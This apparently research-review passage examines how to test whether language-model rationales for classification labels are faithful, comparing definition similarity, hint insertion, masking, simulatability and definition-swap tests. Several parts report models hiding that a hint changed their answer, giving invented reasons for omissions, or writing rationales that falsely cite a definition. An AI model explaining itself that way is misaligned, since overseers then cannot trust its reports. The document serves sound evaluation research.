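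The best score also depended on the use, with METEOR better for grading individual solutions and BERTScore better for ranking models. On the 15 tasks from which the 45 solutions came, METEOR had a per-item correlation of 0.61 with the judge's grades and BERTScore had 0.48. Across the twelve models, METEOR had a correlation of 0.63 and BERTScore had 0.83. The per-item figures are ordinary correlations and the per-model figures are rank correlations, so they are only roughly comparable.

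### Scores trained on human judgments

A score doesn't need a reference explanation if it comes from a model that has learned which explanations people accept. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested four such scores on explanations of whether one text supports another. Three crowdworkers rated each of 1,560 explanations from 13 models on the four-point scale used in *e-ViL*.

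| Score | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.484 |
| Themis | 0.387 |
| TigerScore (counts errors, so negative is better) | -0.219 |
| Auto-J | 0.123 |

Acceptability is an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human judgments of whether explanations were acceptable. The other three are language models trained to evaluate many kinds of text, and they produce a written analysis as well as a rating. Acceptability did best on all three datasets, which suggests that training on the relevant kind of judgment mattered more than a general ability to evaluate text. Its training data also came from a closely related task, which gave it an advantage.

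Yang and colleagues did not test cosine similarity or any overlap score, so their results do not show how much better Acceptability is than those scores. A correlation of 0.484 corresponds to ordering about 67% of pairs correctly. That is useful for filtering a large dataset, but it would still leave many mistakes.

Averaging by model did not improve every score's agreement with the human ratings. Across the 13 models' averages, the rank correlation with those ratings is about 0.59 for Acceptability but only 0.35 for Themis, slightly below Themis's per-item correlation. Twelve of the models had average ratings between 0.59 and 0.68, so there was little difference between them for a score to detect.

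A simple word count might agree with human ratings as well as these scores do. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the length of an explanation had a rank correlation of 0.458 with human ratings and 0.506 with ratings by language models. The task was different, so these figures are not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues'. But if word count had correlated as well with human ratings in *e-ViL*, it would have beaten every score tested there.

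### High similarity without agreement

Two recent studies show how cosine similarity can be high when people would see a disagreement. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the reasons that seven models and a human rater gave for their scores on 30 student essays. One might expect the reasons to be most alike when the scores matched. Here are the average cosines for three of the models:

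| Model | Same score as the human | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.597 | 0.610 |

The model's and the human's reasons were slightly more similar when their scores differed. With only 30 essays and one person's reasons, this could be chance, and a one-point difference on a scale of 0 to 6 is small. Hua and colleagues also removed stopwords, including "not", before computing the embeddings, which may have made opposite judgments look alike. Even so, the cosines gave no useful indication of whether the model and the human had reached the same score.

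Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, studied summaries of survey responses about work. Human analysts identified the themes in each set of responses and listed the concepts in them. The Inductive Conceptual Rating (ICR) is the share of concepts on which a model's summary and the analysts' list agree. If a summary includes three of the analysts' four concepts and adds one they did not find, the ICR is 3/5, or 0.6.

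With 100 responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary had a cosine similarity of 0.89 and a BERTScore of 0.91, but an ICR of only 0.35. Across five datasets and two models, the ICR ranged from 0.35 to 0.76 while the similarity scores stayed high. Human summaries had an ICR of at least 0.86, partly because human analysts also produced the list.

The gap between 0.89 and 0.35 is less dramatic than it looks because the two numbers are on different scales. Perez and colleagues report no random-pair baseline, and two texts about attitudes to work might have a high cosine whatever they say. The similarity scores also compare the summary with the original responses, whereas ICR compares it with the analysts' concepts. The more convincing evidence is that summaries with nearly the same similarity scores had very different ICRs. With 50 responses, the human and model summaries had identical BERTScores but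 ICRs of 1.00 and 0.69.

Cosine similarity detects mistakes better when they change what the text is about. *From Small to Large* (2026) used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare models' answers to medical questions with the correct answers. Answers that a model judge accepted had an average cosine of 0.695, compared with 0.284 for those it rejected. The averages were much closer, at 0.571 and 0.431, in a second task where models reconstructed a question and the texts were longer. A wrong diagnosis is easy to detect because it usually names a different disease, but a rationale that misapplies a definition is harder to detect because it usually mentions the right concepts.

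### Comparing a text with a concept

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure most like definition similarity, though it doesn't study rationales. It tests ways of making language models write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. It measures success by the cosine similarity between the concept's name and the generated text, using a Sentence-BERT encoder. As with a label definition, every text about carrots is compared with the same short description of the topic.

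Macocco and colleagues checked this measure against a model judge that rated each text 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept. The rank correlation was 0.97. They had also checked the judge against human ratings of about 1,200 texts and found good agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.78.

However, the 0.97 is a per-system correlation across 48 combinations of model and method, each averaged over 60 concepts with 1,000 texts per concept. Averaging 60,000 texts removes almost all the noise, so the per-item correlation could be far lower. The systems were also easy to tell apart, because they ranged from models with no instruction to mention carrots to models that wrote about almost nothing else.

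Some texts that scored well for the presence of the concept were very badly written. One model kept repeating that if you are a carrot, you are a carrot. The judge marked such texts down only on its separate scales for fluency and following instructions. A rationale that copies its definition presents the same problem. The study is good evidence that average cosine similarity can show whether a system writes about the right topic, which is the first requirement for a rationale, but it provides no evidence that cosine similarity can show whether a rationale applies a definition correctly.

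### What carries over to definitions

The patent experts' ratings are the main exception to the use of reference explanations, but those experts were partly rating how well a rationale fitted the definitions. We still don't know how well definition similarity in general correlates with independent human ratings, and none of the figures above can be used to estimate it.

Some of the lessons should carry over to label definitions, because they do not depend on where the comparison text comes from. A rationale can be correct in more than one way, similarity can reflect length and style, and a score that correlates well with human ratings across systems can still be unreliable for single rationales.

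The finding that overlap scores can beat embeddings in templated text probably does not apply to comparisons with label definitions. In *BenGER* and *GLUCOSE*, good answers resembled references about the same facts, whereas a definition contains no facts about the item being labeled.

These studies may underestimate definition similarity because both *e-ViL* and Yang and colleagues collected ratings only for explanations of correct answers. Evaluators who have a definition often want to catch rationales about the wrong category, like the antenna explanation for a digital-communication patent. Those should be among the easiest errors for cosine similarity to detect, but a sample of correct answers will contain few of them.

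Even a perfect correlation with human ratings would show only that the score tracks plausibility, not that the rationales are faithful.

To test definition similarity properly, people who had read the posts would need to rate rationales for both correct and incorrect labels. They should rate separately whether each rationale is about the right category and whether it applies the definition correctly, since the score may well agree better with one rating than the other. Word count and ROUGE would be simple baselines.

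The researcher should also calculate the correlation within each label. Suppose that rationales for "threat" have cosines of about 0.70 and ratings of about 4, while rationales for "other" have cosines of about 0.40 and ratings of about 2, perhaps because "other" is hard to define and explain. The correlation over all the rationales would be high even if good "threat" rationales scored no higher than bad ones. Three hundred rationales for a single label would be enough for a reasonable estimate. A correlation of 0.30, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.40.

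## What similarity to a definition says about faithfulness

Definition similarity cannot distinguish a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one with the same wording, because the score depends only on the text of the rationale and the definition, not on how the model reached its label.

Suppose two models label the post about the broken arm a threat. The first applies the definition, while the second only reacts to the words "break" and "arm". If both write rationale A (the writer warns that they will hurt the person they are addressing), the rationale accurately describes what only the first model did, but any encoder gives it the same cosine similarity to the definition in both cases. BLEU and ROUGE also give it the same scores, and a judge, human or machine, who reads only the post, the definition and the rationale can't tell the two cases apart.

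The two models would label the post "My doctor thinks I will break my arm if I keep skating like this" differently. It contains the same words but no threat, so only the second model would mislabel it.

This argument applies to identical texts. Faithful and unfaithful rationales may still tend to differ in wording, and a text score could then pick up some of the difference on average. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests metrics by editing a model so that the researchers know what it relies on, then counting how often a metric ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. In its example, a model correctly answers that Rihanna is not a researcher, relying on the fact that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her album sales would be unfaithful, and a good metric should rank it lower. The same test would suit definition similarity.

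Some measures presented as tests of faithfulness also don't test what the model used to reach its answer. *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models* (Patil, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's rationales with the words that most influenced a separate, much simpler classifier. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics, the rationales mentioned about 52% of the words that supported the label when DeepSeek-R1 was right and 30% when it was wrong. This difference could help an evaluator find errors, but DeepSeek-R1 may not have used the same words as the simpler classifier.

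Agreement with people does not settle the question either. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and language models judge 500 moral scenarios and select reasons from fixed lists. Three leading models matched the majority human label 88–89% of the time. But when everyone chose which moral principles an everyday wrong violated, the average Jaccard overlap between a person's choices and a model's was only 0.35. (Two people had an overlap of 0.42, so much of the difference is ordinary disagreement.)

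In one scenario, a driver refuses to pay a toll "because I stole this car". All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while the models all called it morally wrong. So definitions of "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" would match different rationales for the same verdict. Machidon and colleagues point out that the stated reasons are still not evidence of what caused the models' answers.

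### What a low score can show

The best argument for definition similarity is that a model applying a definition should usually mention its conditions. If the rationale for "threat" mentions neither harm nor a target, the model may not have applied the definition.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model applies the definition to 80 of 100 posts and takes a shortcut on the other 20. Its rationales score low on 8 of the 80 posts and 6 of the 20. Shortcuts then account for 43% of the 14 low scores, compared with 20% of all posts, so it makes sense to check the low-scoring rationales first. Shortcuts also account for 16% of the 86 high scores. A high score is weak evidence that the model applied the definition, because a fluent model can mention the definition's conditions whether or not it used them.

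The next table tests this case with four explanations of the same label. The last column gives each explanation's word overlap with the definition of a threat.

| What the model did | Rationale | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the definition | The writer expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person. | Yes | 0.74 |
| Applied the definition | They will break someone's arm. | Yes | 0 |
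| Reacted to "break your arm" | Posts containing "break your arm" are usually threats. | Yes | 0 |
| Reacted to "break your arm" | The writer expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person. | No | 0.74 |

The second rationale is short and faithful, so its low score wrongly suggests a problem. An encoder would probably score it higher than ROUGE does, but still below the first. The third rationale's low score is partly justified, because the model did not apply the definition. But the rationale accurately reports the shortcut, which an evaluator would want to know about. The fourth rationale gets the highest score even though it hides the shortcut.

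A filter that keeps only high-scoring rationales would discard one that accurately reports a shortcut and keep one that falsely cites the definition. A model trained on the filtered rationales could learn to hide its shortcuts. Definition similarity indicates whether a rationale presents the definition as the basis for the label, but the evaluator has to run the model again to find out whether the label was actually based on it.

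### Changing the input

One test of faithfulness is to add something to the input that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, the addition influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the addition.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without a hint, then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. The hint changed the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 35.5% for the one about an earlier conversation.

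These rates depend on what counts as acknowledgement. A second method, which counted certain keywords as acknowledgement and sent unclear cases to three other judges, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. A keyword rule counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to classify whether the answer depended on the hint.

The final answer often omitted a hint that the reasoning mentioned. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. This matters for definition similarity because evaluators usually score the explanation shown to users, not the longer reasoning before it. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. That may be too strong, since the prompt told them to select an answer, not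 to explain it, and a short answer has little room to mention a hint.

A model's explanation of its own answer can be false. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a reason to omit something from an answer into a model's reasoning, then asked the model why it was missing. Some explanations disclosed the inserted reason, some were vague, and some gave a specific but false cause. One false explanation, for a question about the 20th century, was that Einstein was missing because he had done most of his work before then. Without the inserted reason, the model had included Einstein in about 99% of its answers.

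Leaving a factor out of an explanation is less serious than inventing one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A rationale of one or two sentences has to leave something out, and the factors it does mention may also have influenced the answer. Omitting a hint that changes the answer by itself is still serious.

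An evaluator could adapt the test to moderation by adding "A senior moderator considers this a threat" to borderline posts. If the label changes to "threat" and the rationale mentions only harm and intent, the rationale omits the reason for the change, but it could still score high on similarity to the definition.

### Removing the cited evidence

If a rationale cites certain words as evidence, removing them should make the model less confident in its label, and keeping only those words should leave it about as confident as before. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, use two standard measures of this kind. For an input $x$, a predicted label $y$ and cited words $c$,

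$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus c),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid c)$$

Suppose a model gives the label "threat" a probability of 0.90. Removing the phrase "break your arm" lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only that phrase lowers it to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both suggest that the phrase mattered.

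Muscato and colleagues applied these measures to small hate speech classifiers whose rationales were highlighted words. On HateXplain, a dataset of English social media posts, the system whose highlights best matched people's had a token F1 of 0.681 and a comprehensiveness of 0.406. The system most affected by removing its highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.479 but a token F1 of only 0.504. On a Portuguese dataset, however, one system did best on both measures.

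The method can fail if the model barely uses the input. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked language models which words were most important, masked those words and counted how often the label changed. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, Mistral-7B was strongly biased towards particular labels and never changed its label even when the entire input was masked. No explanation could pass the test there, so a low rate of changes would not show that an explanation had cited the wrong words.

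After further training on the task, Mistral-7B changed its label for 69% of items when Fayyaz and colleagues masked all the words. It changed its label for only 16% when they masked the words it had cited, compared with 27% for random words and 50% for words chosen by people. The model sometimes cited too few words, or words that were not in the text, which may partly explain the low figure. On a dataset of medical biographies, where Mistral-7B already performed well without further training, masking its cited words changed 19% of labels, compared with 6% for random words.

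Deleting words can also produce text unlike the model's usual input. In the running example, replacing "break your arm" with "buy you a coffee" would be a better test than deleting the phrase. If the label is still "threat" after the replacement, the rationale probably doesn't identify what the model relied on.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next, a property called *simulatability*. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language-model judge.

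Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The two patients differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

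$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain was between 11% and 37%, so the explanations carried information about the models' behaviour.

The explanations could also mislead. In roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Its first explanation would closely match a written definition of that principle.

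Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families showed smaller falls. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. This is reasonable, but nearly nine-tenths of the gain for GPT-5 remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to GPT-5's reasoning. So a sensible account of why anyone might give an answer is quite useful for prediction, even if it doesn't describe what this model did.

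The form of the explanation makes a larger difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three small language models 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

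| Explanation | Added accuracy, across three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, found by changing the input | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single most influential word or token | -1.1 to 0.6 |

A rationale for a label is often written after the answer, and explanations of this kind helped only a little. Fluency did not help much either. A fixed sentence that quoted the most influential passage was far more useful than a fluent paraphrase of the influential text.

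Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning comes from information about the passage, not the model. Both questions in a pair come from the same passage, so the reasoning for the first can contain the answer to the second. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office was founded. When Hong and Roth used Llama-3's reasoning to predict the other two models, it still added 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when they used it to predict Llama-3 itself.

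Moderators could run a simple version of this test. They would read a rationale for one post, predict the label for a slightly different post, and compare their accuracy with that of colleagues who had not read the rationale.

### Swapped and corrupted definitions

The tests so far change the item or ask about another one. To find out whether a model uses a label definition, an evaluator can change the definition itself. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, did this with four models and four datasets:

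- **e-SNLI:** whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither
- **HateXplain:** whether a post is hate speech, offensive or normal
- **WellXplain:** which aspect of wellbeing a post about mental health concerns
- **WiCE:** whether evidence supports a claim fully, partly or not at all

The first experiment swapped definitions among the label names. Three labels allow six pairings of names and definitions, one correct and five wrong. The performance measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. Each cell shows the MCC with the correct pairing, then the average over the five wrong ones.

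| Model | e-SNLI | HateXplain | WellXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.42, 0.27 | 0.35, 0.17 | 0.32, 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 0.42, 0.34 | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.13, 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.20, 0.06 | 0.32, 0.11 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.03 |

What a small gap implies depends on which labels counted as correct after a swap. The paper does not spell this out. Mohammadi and colleagues treat a fall as a sign that the model relied on the definitions, which makes sense only if they kept the original labels as the right answers. On that reading, GPT-4's small gap on e-SNLI means that it mostly ignored the swapped definitions and kept to the usual meanings of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". (If they had changed the right answers to fit the new definitions, the same small gap would mean that GPT-4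 followed them almost perfectly.)

A rough calculation shows how closely GPT-4 followed the swapped definitions. Three of the five wrong pairings swap two definitions and leave the third in place. A perfect classifier that followed them would still match the original label for a third of the items, which is chance level, so its MCC would be 0. The other two pairings move all three definitions, so it would never match the original label and its MCC would be -0.5. The average over the five pairings is -0.2, which becomes -0.17 when scaled to GPT-4's normal MCC of 0.83. The observed drop from 0.83 to 0.74 is about 9% of the drop to -0.17, as if GPT-4 had followed the swapped definitions for about 9% of its answers. The same calculation for HateXplain gives about 30%. The calculation assumes evenly spread errors and equal numbers of each label, and some of the drop may come from confusion, so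 the true shares could be lower.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally prioritise the definitions in the prompt. GPT-4's scores do not support this if the original labels were the right answers. They fit better with GPT-4 relying mainly on familiar meanings and giving the definitions more weight in specialised tasks. Mistral-7B shows no gap on HateXplain, but this is uninformative because its score was already close to chance.

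The second experiment introduced errors into the definitions. An "incorrect" definition reversed the meaning, for example by defining contradiction as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. A "slightly incorrect" one made a smaller change, such as defining entailment as a case where the second sentence is possibly true. On e-SNLI, LLaMA-3 scored 0.08 with incorrect definitions, 0.32 with slightly incorrect ones and 0.36 with correct ones. Phi-3 scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23, so its score barely changed with the correctness of the definitions.

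GPT-4 declined to answer on e-SNLI when the definitions were incorrect, apparently because it detected the conflict. With slightly incorrect definitions it scored 0.83, the same as with correct ones. On HateXplain, its score rose from 0.31 to 0.36 to 0.44 as the definitions improved. The unchanged e-SNLI score is more worrying for an evaluator who plans to adjust a codebook, because a small change to a condition had no visible effect on accuracy.

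Small differences in these tables call for some caution, because Mistral-7B scored 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32 on e-SNLI in three experiments that all seem to have used correct definitions. That spread is larger than most gaps between the scores for correct and swapped definitions.

### When explanations and labels move apart

Mohammadi and colleagues also scored the models' explanations with ROUGE, against reference explanations from the datasets. They compared prompts with no definition, the experts' definition, the experts' definition plus examples, and an "adjusted" definition that the model wrote from similar training items. Here are the results for Mistral-7B on HateXplain:

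| Prompt | MCC of labels | ROUGE of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Experts' definition | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Experts' definition and examples | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted definition | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The explanations were most similar to the references when the labels were no better than chance, and least similar when the labels were most accurate. This may be because HateXplain's human rationales are words highlighted in the post, so a model that quotes most of the post in its explanation could get a high ROUGE score whatever label it chose.

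The two scores sometimes rise together. On WellXplain, replacing the experts' definition with an adjusted one raised LLaMA-3's MCC from 0.16 to 0.44 and its ROUGE from 0.04 to 0.40. But on HateXplain, an evaluator using ROUGE alone would have chosen the worst prompt for Mistral-7B.

This separation shows that a change to the prompt can improve the labels without making the explanations look better, or the reverse. So if an explanation score rises after someone adds definitions to a prompt, that is poor evidence that the model now uses them to choose labels. The separation alone doesn't prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because an explanation can accurately describe the bad reasons behind a bad label.

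### A combined test: swap two definitions

A swap is more informative if the evaluator looks at individual answers instead of an overall score. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) paired each label name with another label's definition and recorded whether each answer from the model fitted the new definition, the original label or neither.

On news reports of US protests, Mistral-7B's answers fitted the new definition 11% of the time and the original label 56%. With eight labels, random guessing would fit the new definition about 12% of the time. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the figures were 13% and 21%, and most answers fitted neither. Training the model on human-labelled examples made its answers fit the original labels more often, but not the new definitions. A model can therefore become more accurate without making more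 use of the codebook.

Mishra and colleagues looked only at labels. A test that also uses the rationale can involve both the model and definition similarity. The following version is an illustration, not a published method.

In the running example, "threat" normally has the *intent* definition ("expresses intent to cause physical harm") and "incitement" has the *encouragement* definition ("encourages others to cause physical harm"). Given the post about the broken arm, the model answers "threat" and its rationale is closest to the intent definition. The evaluator then swaps the two definitions but keeps the label names in place, and runs the model again. The model's label may or may not change, and its rationale may or may not move closer to the encouragement definition.

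| Label after the swap | Rationale is closest to | Does the rationale match its label's new definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement (moved) | Intent (stayed) | Yes |
| Threat (stayed) | Encouragement (moved) | Yes |
| Threat (stayed) | Intent (stayed) | No |
| Incitement (moved) | Encouragement (moved) | No |

**Only the label changes.** The post still expresses intent, and "incitement" now has the intent definition, so the model has chosen the right label under the new scheme. Its rationale still describes the post correctly. A model that applies the definitions should behave this way, and this result is the best evidence of faithfulness the test can provide.

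**Only the rationale changes.** The model keeps the label "threat" but now falsely explains that the writer encourages others to cause harm. It probably chose the label from its name, then wrote a rationale to match whichever definition was paired with it. Definition similarity would be high both before and after the swap, so the score alone cannot reveal this failure.

**Neither the label nor the rationale changes.** The model still answers "threat" because the writer intends harm. It has used the ordinary meaning of the word instead of the new definition. The rationale may well reflect that faithfully, but it is not evidence that the model follows the codebook. Its similarity to the definition of "threat" would be high before the swap and low after it.

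**Both the label and the rationale change.** The model answers "incitement", which is now right, but explains that the writer encourages others. It may have used the new definition to choose the label and the usual meaning of "incitement" to explain it, or it may be confused. Either way, the rationale is not an account of soundly applying the definition.

Suppose the results for 100 posts are 15, 40, 35 and 10, in the order of the table. After the swap, 55 rationales match the definition of their label, but in only 15 of those cases did the label follow the definitions. A high average similarity would then mostly reflect rationales written to fit the definition of a label that was chosen some other way.

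Several precautions make the results easier to trust. It is doubtful that the encoder can tell the two definitions apart, since they share most of their words, so the evaluator should first test it on rationales written for each definition, or ask a person to decide which definition a rationale matches. Any examples in the prompt also need new labels, because Mishra and colleagues found that examples have a strong influence of their own. The evaluator should also search the prompt for leftover label names. In a similar swap, He and colleagues left some original names in the instructions and definitions, so they could not attribute the model's low scores to familiar meanings alone. Because some labels change when only the order of the entries changes, the evaluator also needs a comparison run that reorders the codebook without swapping anything.

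A swap is also an unusual instruction, and a model that normally follows definitions might treat "incitement" paired with the definition of a threat as a mistake and correct it, much as GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions contradicted its prior knowledge. A milder test changes one condition. The example definition covers only harm to people, so "I will set fire to your car tonight" falls outside it. If the evaluator adds "or damage to their property", a model that applies the definition should change its label to "threat" and mention the car. A model that labels the post a threat under both versions is not using that condition, even if its second rationale quotes the new words exactly.
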